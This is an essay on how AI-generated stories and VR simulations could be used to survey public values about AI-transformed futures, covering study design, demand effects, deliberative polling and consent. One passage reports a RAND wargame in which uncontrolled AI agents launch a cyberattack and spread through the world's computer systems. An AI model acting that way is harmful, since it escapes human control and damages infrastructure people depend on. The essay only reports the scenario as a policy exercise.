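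The conjunction fallacy depends partly on how the question is worded. In the best-known example, most people think that Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Klaus Fiedler found that the error rate fell from 91% to 22% when he asked how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. But a 2021 replication by Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues found that such questions don't always remove the error.

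Two recent papers report tests of AI-written stories about the future. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policies. In preregistered experiments with 1,007 and 894 people, it made distant risks feel closer, even to people who disliked AI. Its effect on their attitudes to the policies varied a lot:

| Topic | Compared with reading an expert's scenario | Compared with writing about an unrelated topic |
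|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.16 standard deviations | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The large result for cybersecurity suggests that personal detail can matter much more than an expert's description, which seems to have moved attitudes by only about 0.13 standard deviations (0.67 − 0.54). But the greater support could have been because people cared more about an attack on satellites, thought one was more likely, or both.

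*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports that, compared with a control group, people who read narratives about climate change felt better about a future in which society acts and worse about one in which it doesn't. But they also thought the good future was less likely. This comes from an exploratory analysis, so it may not replicate. One possible reason is that a detailed account of success shows how much has to go right. Researchers should ask people how likely they think a vivid future is, rather than assume that vividness always makes it seem likelier.

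Institutions may make the same mistake as individuals. Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI companies were running war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products. Lawson (2026) objects in *The Day After 2* that news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat, reasoning that serious people are worried enough to rehearse for it. The companies may have good reasons to worry, but the war games themselves are not evidence of the threat.

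### Judging one branch or the whole lottery

Even if a simulation doesn't change the respondent's sense of the odds, it usually shows her one future, while a policy could lead to any of several. Suppose handing public services to AI can go well or badly. She scores keeping human offices as 0, the good outcome as 5 and the bad outcome as −20, and she thinks the bad one has a 10% chance of happening. Her expected value for the policy is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5, which is above 0, so she should support it.

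She then spends twenty minutes in the bad outcome and comes out opposed. That could have happened in at least two ways:

| What the simulation changed | Chance of the bad outcome | Value of the bad outcome | Expected value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | −20 | 2.5 |
| How likely it seems | 30% | −20 | −2.5 |
| How bad it seems | 10% | −50 | −0.5 |

In the second row, her values haven't changed. She has become more pessimistic because she has just seen the bad outcome, which is probably a mistake. In the third row, she may have learned how bad the outcome would be. A researcher who records only that she now opposes the policy can't tell which happened. She may also have rated the city she visited rather than the decision to risk ending up there.

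It would be better to ask her how good or bad each outcome would be, and to get the probabilities elsewhere. But nobody has reliable probabilities for transformative AI. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use as a benchmark, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, while the mean estimate was 16.2%.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by working out where her answer would change. With her original scores, she supports the policy as long as the chance of the bad outcome is below 20%, because 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20. A government could use that threshold even while experts still disagreed about the odds. But the calculation assumes she weighs outcomes by their probability, and she might reasonably refuse any policy whose worst outcome is bad enough.

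### Whose values should count?

People who ask the public about a transformed future may want to learn one of three things. If they want to know what people think now, a short text is enough, even if the future it describes never arrives. If they want to know what people would think if they were well informed, a simulation may help, but it has to be accurate about whatever affects the answer. They may also want to know what the people living in that future would think, and those people may have different values from people today.

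In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes a systematic study of how values could change. A society can start or stop valuing something, widen or narrow the circle of beings whose interests count, or change its priorities. New arguments or new material conditions can cause these changes. Danaher draws on the historian Ian Morris, who links a society's values to how it obtains energy. Farming societies depended on manual labour, often by slaves, and came to see large inequalities as justified. Societies that run on fossil fuels are more committed to political and gender equality.

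Danaher suggests that values over the coming decades will depend on whether a society relies most on the intelligence of individuals, of groups working together, or of machines. He presents this as informed speculation. If he is roughly right, living with AI-run offices could change how much people value handling their own affairs, which is one of the things they would judge in a survey about such offices.

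People can also keep a value but change what they mean by it. de Wildt and Schweizer (2022), in *Exploring value change*, give the example of the "safe cigarette", whose better filter and lower nicotine changed the idea of a healthy choice from not smoking to smoking the safer product. Similarly, "having my appeal heard" might mean a conversation with a person today and a review by an independent AI system in thirty years. A respondent and her granddaughter could both say they value it but want different institutions to handle their appeals.

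Values don't always keep moving in one direction, which makes it hard to forecast these changes and ask AI developers to prepare for them. In the US General Social Survey, the share of people who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, then fell to 55% in 2024. Some of the fall may reflect a change in how the survey reached people.

de Wildt and Schweizer use a more cautious method called cross-impact balances. Experts score how strongly each factor in a scenario promotes or hinders the others, from −3 to 3. Software then searches for combinations in which the factors support one another, and it can check up to ten billion of them. This can't show which values people will hold, but it could help a designer choose several coherent futures to simulate instead of one favourite.

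A respondent in a headset still can't speak for the people who would live in the simulated future. She arrives with her present values, and a short visit can't reproduce adaptation or a transformative experience. She may also have trouble entering into a moral outlook she rejects, a difficulty philosophers call imaginative resistance. Danaher replies that historians, anthropologists and tourists understand outlooks they don't share. This seems right, but it only means she could describe the inhabitants' values, not report them as her own.

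Here too, people who already live with something similar may be a better guide. Danaher mentions Virginia Eubanks's argument that poorer communities in the United States face much more surveillance and decision-making by algorithms than wealthier ones.

For decisions about what to build now, the informed views of present people seem the best standard. Future inhabitants' approval is a poor standard because the decision helps produce it. Officials could defend almost any system by pointing out that people who grew up with it would like it. But present people shouldn't have the final say either. As Danaher notes, most societies for a very long time regarded slaves and women as morally inferior, and we are lucky that they couldn't build those values into machines that later generations couldn't change. So researchers should also ask respondents which decisions they would want their grandchildren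 to be able to reverse.

### AI scenario exercises

People already role-play futures with advanced AI, though mostly to prepare for crises. The research organisation RAND has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and academics, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

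*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these games. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours as senior members of the US National Security Council. They first respond to a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it and are spreading through the world's computer systems. Notetakers record what the players discuss and recommend.

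RAND has since published more *Infinite Potential* reports on other scenarios. In one, 119 people took part in ten exercises about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). Another covers 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026 (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026). In nearly all of these games, players warned that AI could replace whole categories of workers very quickly.

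These games show which problems experienced people notice, but it would be hard to infer anyone's values from them. Many players speak for an assigned office, so a player acting as a defence secretary may recommend something she would personally oppose. Players are also chosen for their careers and expertise, not to represent the public. And their recommendations depend heavily on what they think is happening. In the cyberattack game, players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so two players with the same values could easily have disagreed.

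*Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race to build advanced AI, gives players more control over the future. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policies and decides how to divide its AI research, and a facilitator works out the results. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) presents three senior facilitators' reflections on 43 games. They found that races tended to be destabilising and that players often turned to international agreements. But one of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. That is a legitimate aim for training, but anyone using the game for a value survey would have to show that players hadn't simply learned to share its designers' worries. The article leaves the evaluation of players to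 later work.

The closest before-and-after data seem to come from an event that involved no simulation. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, he and Kestin had a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin also raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

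| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event had no control group, and the people who came were already much more worried than most. Some may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped for. Kestin and Soares take the participants' greater confidence as further evidence that their beliefs had changed. Their beliefs probably had changed, but a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not the speaker is right.

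The more useful result is that newcomers changed their answers more than any other group. This could be because they learned something or because they were the easiest to sway. Nearly everyone is a newcomer to life in a society transformed by AI, so a simulation of one could change people's answers a lot for either reason.

### Worlds made to order

Designers used to need months to build a virtual city, which is one reason most simulations show only one future. Generative world models could change this. These AI systems can produce a place a user can move through from just a written description or a picture. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generated scenes in real time as the user moved and kept them consistent for a few minutes. Later that year, World Labs released Marble, which makes lasting 3D places that people can view in a headset. Genie 3 had trouble with interactions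 between several characters, but newer systems may handle this better.

If simulated worlds were easy to generate, researchers could practically show respondents five futures instead of one, including some that go well. But a world model, like a reader, has to fill the gaps in a short description, and it fills them with patterns from its training data. A request for "a city run by AI" may well produce glass towers and drones because films are full of them.

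Simulating how a future looks is easier than specifying how its institutions work. Whether a respondent can accept an AI-run housing office depends on who can overrule its decisions, how long an appeal takes and what happens to her family in the meantime. A world model can generate the waiting room in seconds, but someone still has to decide how the appeal works.

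## How could a study tell correction from steering?

Researchers can measure how much a designer's choices affect people's answers, even though they can't prevent the effect. To do this, they need to randomly assign people to different versions of the same scenario. They also need a way to judge the answers independently of the scenario's author.

Suppose a team wants to know whether people support handing public administration to AI systems. It starts with a fact sheet covering the AI-run offices' speed, error rate, appeals process and cost, and how many clerks lose their jobs. Every version of the scenario except a short text has to convey all these facts. The versions may differ in which scenes they dwell on, what the AI clerk sounds like and how the story ends.

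### What each group shows

The team randomly assigns people to one of five versions and then asks everyone the same yes-or-no question. All the percentages are invented.

| What people see | Support (invented) |
|---|---|
| Short text | 40% |
| Long text with the same facts as the simulation | 45% |
| Balanced simulation | 52% |
| Simulation by a designer who is hopeful about AI administration | 66% |
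| Simulation by a designer who expects it to go badly | 38% |

Three subtractions separate the effects:

- Information: 45 − 40 = 5 points
- Medium: 52 − 45 = 7 points
- Slant: 66 − 38 = 28 points

Without a group that reads the long text, the team would compare 52% with 40% and credit the simulation with all 12 points, although reading alone could have produced five of them. Those five points may not come entirely from the facts in the text, because people who read a longer text also spend longer thinking about the topic. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015), an experiment on public deliberation, included a similar reading group. All participants received background materials, but 377 only read, while 961 took part in discussions.

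The 28-point difference shows how much the result depends on who makes the simulation. It doesn't measure manipulation, since each designer might sincerely and accurately show a future that could happen. But a team that hired only one of the two designers would have reported either strong support or clear opposition, depending on which one it hired. The designers also need equal budgets, or a difference in skill will look like a difference in slant.

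A sixth group could watch the balanced simulation as an ordinary video, as Chung's participants did with the Amazon. If 50% of this group supported AI administration (also an invented figure), five of the seven points would come from seeing the offices and two from being surrounded by them.

A seventh group could tour a simulated harbour in a headset and then read the short text about AI. If 43% of this group were in favour, against 40% of those who only read the short text, using an impressive headset would by itself have made people three points more favourable towards AI. Some of the seven points might then have nothing to do with public offices.

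The team should also ask every group again after a few weeks, including those who only read, because people in the kidney studies often changed their answers without any simulation.

A study like this would need about 800 people per group (7.84 × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.07² ≈ 800) to have an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. Detecting the five-point gap would take about 1,500 per group, and detecting the 28-point gap fewer than 50. Many of the VR experiments on moral choice had between 20 and 60 people per group. A study of that size would probably detect the effect of slant but miss the effect of the medium.

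### Why the seven points are ambiguous

The percentages don't show whether the seven-point difference is a correction. The long text may have said that AI offices save each family days of waiting, and the simulation may have helped people grasp what that would mean for them. Or the AI clerk's pleasant voice may have raised support. Support would be 52% in both cases. The readers' 45% isn't an unbiased baseline either.

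The balanced simulation may also lean to one side. Its 52% is halfway between 66% and 38%, but that midpoint depends on how persuasive the two designers were. If a neutral simulation would have left support at 45%, the hopeful version added 21 points, and the balanced version would need only a third of that slant to reach 52%.

Seven points is also a net figure. The simulation might have won over 7% of people and put off nobody, or won over 20% and put off 13%. In the second case, it could be correcting some people and misleading others. The team could find out how many people changed their answers in each direction by also asking them before the simulation, though some would then stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

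### How deliberative polls aim for balance

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, is probably the most developed attempt to inform people without steering them. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers first poll a random sample and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and answer the original questions again. The lab says the changes in their answers represent the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged.

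*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll that brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a weekend in 2019. An advisory committee with differing views checked the briefings for balance and accuracy, and every policy option came with arguments for and against. Stanford News (2021) reports that the organisers also kept the words "Democrat", "Republican", "Trump" and "Obama" out of the briefings, and out of the discussions as far as possible. A designer could similarly leave out which party had introduced the AI-run offices.

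There is some evidence that this works. The voters in Dallas moved left on immigration and right on the economy, which would be surprising if the organisers had been pushing one party's views. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research finding that elites can't easily manipulate such groups through framing. The Stanford Woods Institute reports that participants rate the briefings and experts very highly, but this is weaker evidence, because people in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments could barely tell which partners made more false claims.

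A forum on AI glasses shows some of the limits. Meta, which sells such glasses, organised it with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab in November 2025, and 319 Americans took part. Afterwards, 20% agreed that the AI-assisted discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The share who could correctly describe frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. So a balanced briefing can leave people almost as uninformed as before on some points.

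The committee that vetted the briefings also supplied many of the experts, as it had in an earlier forum (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). If its members overlooked something in the briefings, they might overlook it again when speaking as experts. Participants also may not read the briefings. For a poll in California, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab told participants not to worry if they hadn't read them, and played five-minute video versions before each session.

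The glasses forum also asked people to imagine that AI glasses are common ten years from now. Before deliberating, 74.1% wanted to control when the glasses recorded in that future, compared with 72.5% for the present. The similar results may mean that people's wish for control doesn't depend on how common the glasses are, or that a sentence about the future didn't lead them to imagine it. A simulation of that future could help distinguish these explanations.

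*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polling as a benchmark for how AI systems influence people's views. The team could use the same benchmark for its simulation. If people who deliberated about AI administration ended up near 52% rather than 45%, that would be some reason to see the seven-point difference as a correction. But the deliberators wouldn't have lived under AI-run offices either, so they could miss what people would learn from a good simulation.

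### Five tests that manipulation might pass

Nobody can measure directly what a fully informed adviser would want, but the team could apply five more practical tests.

| Test | Result that suggests a correction | How manipulation could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Factual understanding | People answer more questions about the offices correctly | The designer emphasises true facts that favour one side |
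| Consistency | People give the same view when the question is reworded or reversed | The designer gives people a simple, one-sided view |
| Stability | People give the same answer weeks later | A misleading scene is memorable |
| Agreement across versions | People who saw opposed versions give the same answer | Both versions contain the same mistake |
| Endorsement after disclosure | People keep their answer once they know the techniques | People defend an answer because they have already given it |

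A quiz can detect the simulation that falsely shows that nobody can appeal, but it can't detect the influence of a clerk's soothing voice in a simulation whose facts are all accurate. The result also depends on what the quiz writer chooses to ask. In the glasses forum, a quiz about definitions would have shown much more learning than one about how language models work.

Consistency checks help catch careless answers. Someone who agrees both that AI should run most public services and that humans should run most of them hasn't formed a clear view. But a person with real doubts may waver between the two wordings, while someone who has absorbed propaganda answers both without hesitation.

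Balanced deliberation can fail the stability test. Fishkin and colleagues scored the Dallas voters' policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. Compared with a control group of 844, the long-term effects on policy views seemed to vanish. In Velez and colleagues' social media test, about 60% of the slanted chatbot's effect remained after three weeks. The delays are too different for a direct comparison, but the results show that the effects of a fair process can fade and those of a slanted one can last for weeks.

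Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading doesn't matter for a public consultation, because its purpose is to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable if people return to their old answers because they have forgotten the arguments. The team could check by reminding them of the main facts at the follow-up and asking again. If a respondent moves from 5 to 3 after the simulation, drifts back to 5, and returns to 3 after reading a one-sentence reminder of how appeals work, her 3 probably rests on that fact and not on the mood of the simulation.

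The hopeful and bleak groups disagree about AI administration as a whole, but they may agree about parts of it. Suppose 83% of the hopeful group and 86% of the bleak group say that a person must hear appeals. A developer could rely on that demand much more than on either group's overall answer. That demand could still be wrong if both simulations made human officers seem fairer than they are.

For the disclosure test, someone other than the designer should explain the techniques, say who paid, and show people what the other groups saw. The readers should get a similar account of how the text was written, so that the disclosure doesn't make people doubt only the simulation. A respondent might still defend her answer out of pride, or reject something true because she resents having been influenced.

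A slanted simulation built from accurate facts could fairly easily pass the first three tests. The last two deserve more weight because they involve people the designer doesn't control.

### Giving the answer researchers want

A person who spends twenty minutes in an expensive headset may guess that the researchers hope it will change her mind, and answer accordingly. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal what researchers expect, and economists call the resulting distortion a "demand effect". A demand effect could produce some of the seven points if people guess the purpose of a simulation more easily than the purpose of a text.

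In *Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence*, Forster, Karimpur and Fiehler (2022) had 44 people in headsets kick virtual soap bubbles. Sometimes their virtual body was invisible, and sometimes it moved with a delay. Another 111 people only watched videos of the task and guessed how it would feel. Both groups gave higher presence ratings when the body was visible and moved without delay. Forster and colleagues conclude that participants were aware of the hypotheses. That may be true, but the viewers may also have predicted a real experience correctly, since it is easy to guess that a delayed body feels strange. People in headsets also reported far more presence than the viewers expected, about 4.7 compared with 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 6.

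Estimates of demand effects vary. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that deliberately varied cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. But the plausible range for a new study ran from −0.46 to 0.89, so people sometimes do the opposite of what they think researchers want.

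Economists and political scientists tend to be less worried about demand effects. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, 2018) describes a method that deliberately induces demand to bound how far it could distort a result. The bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 tasks. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five survey designs with more than 12,000 people and found that revealing the purpose didn't change the results. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) applied strong pressure, which never eliminated an effect or reversed its direction. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

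These findings are less reassuring for an effect as small as seven points. When support is near 50%, a yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so seven points is about 0.14 standard deviations. A demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations could account for nearly all of that, but for a much smaller share of the 28 points of slant.

The team could tell a third of each group that it expects support to rise, tell another third that it expects support to fall, and tell the rest nothing. If the gap between text and simulation is similar in all three, demand probably doesn't explain it. The team could also ask participants what they thought it expected. In *A fragile effect*, an experiment on imagining the future, 15% of 82 participants guessed the prediction correctly, and 12% both guessed it and changed in that direction. Another common precaution, according to a World Bank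 blog post, is to separate the survey from the programme in time and have different people run it. Here, a polling company could ask about AI administration a week later without mentioning the headset.

People may also answer in a way that makes them look good, whatever the researchers expect. Pucci and Gagliardi note that only a few VR studies on moral dilemmas controlled for this.

### People who take the headset off

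Random assignment makes the groups comparable only if people stay in them. *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays*, a meta-analysis, found that across 46 experiments, an average of 15.6% of participants dropped out because of sickness. It left out studies that didn't report dropouts, and the participants' average age was 24, so the rate in a survey of the general public could be quite different. In *Consumption of a diet high in fat and sugar is associated with worse spatial navigation ability in a virtual environment*, 47 of 120 students (39%) couldn't finish because of motion sickness.

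Suppose 15.6% of people leave the balanced simulation, nobody leaves the text group, and the 52% support is measured only among those who finish. If none of the dropouts would have supported AI administration, support in the whole simulation group would be 0.844 × 52 = 43.9%. If all of them would have, it would be 43.9 + 15.6 = 59.5%. The effect of the medium could be anywhere from −1.1 to 14.5 points, even before allowing for chance. These are extreme cases, but people who feel sick in a headset may well be less keen on technology.

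Women may also be more likely than men to drop out. Stanney, Fidopiastis and Foster (2020), in *Virtual Reality Is Sexist*, put men and women on a virtual rollercoaster for 20 minutes. They found that women got sicker, mainly because the headsets didn't fit the distance between their eyes. Better headsets might fix this. However, *Cybersickness and Its Severity Arising from Virtual Reality Content* and *Preregistered test of whether a virtual nose reduces cybersickness* both report no clear difference between the sexes, although the first cites an earlier study in which women got sick more than four times as often as men.

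The simplest remedy is to ask dropouts the survey question and count them in the group they started in. Dropouts are often able to answer. In the navigation study, 46 of the 58 people who got sick or had missing data were well enough to do at least some of the other tasks. Researchers could also have everyone try a headset before assigning the groups, and send home anyone who feels ill. The groups would then be comparable, but they would no longer represent the public. Recruiting volunteers already causes this problem. *Cybersickness Variability by Race* acknowledges that its participants knew they were signing up for VR and that it excluded people very prone to motion sickness.

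Excluding people who felt sick, as Fang and colleagues did in one analysis, undoes the random assignment. Keeping them can also distort the results, because a respondent who feels nauseous may blame the AI clerk. The harbour group would help, since it shows how much a headset affects answers when the simulation has nothing to do with AI.

### Consent, debriefing and withdrawn answers

Participants should know before they start that the simulation might change their views and that their version of it might favour one side. The team needn't say which side, as long as it tells every group the same thing.

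The bleak version needs extra care. Pucci and Gagliardi discuss the Equivalence Principle, under which it is wrong to give someone an experience in a simulation that feels real if it would be wrong to give it to her in reality. Researchers shouldn't take away a respondent's flat to study her reaction, so by this principle they also shouldn't use a headset to make her believe she is losing it. They could have her witness someone else's loss instead, or make it easy for her to stop the simulation.

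Debriefing conflicts with the stability test. If the team tells people about the slant straight away, it can't find out whether the slanted simulation would have had a lasting effect. If it waits a month, it leaves hundreds of people with deliberately tilted views on a live political question for that month. A fair compromise is to debrief the hopeful and bleak groups on the same day and test stability only in the other groups. The team would learn less about how long the slant's effect lasts, but it doesn't need that to judge the seven points.

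Research participants can usually withdraw their data. A study of values should also let them withdraw a changed answer while staying in the study. After the debriefing, they could choose whether the team counts their answer from before the simulation, their answer from after it, or neither. They should have the same choice at the follow-up, because they may need time to decide whether they learned something from the simulation.

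The team then has to report withdrawals carefully. Suppose the hopeful group has 800 people, 528 of them (66%) support AI administration, and 120 of those supporters withdraw their answers after the debriefing. If the team deletes these 120 people, support is 408 out of 680, or 60%. If it keeps them in the total, support is 408 out of 800, or 51%, with another 15% withdrawn. Keeping them is more honest, because deleting them would hide the people who felt misled by the simulation.
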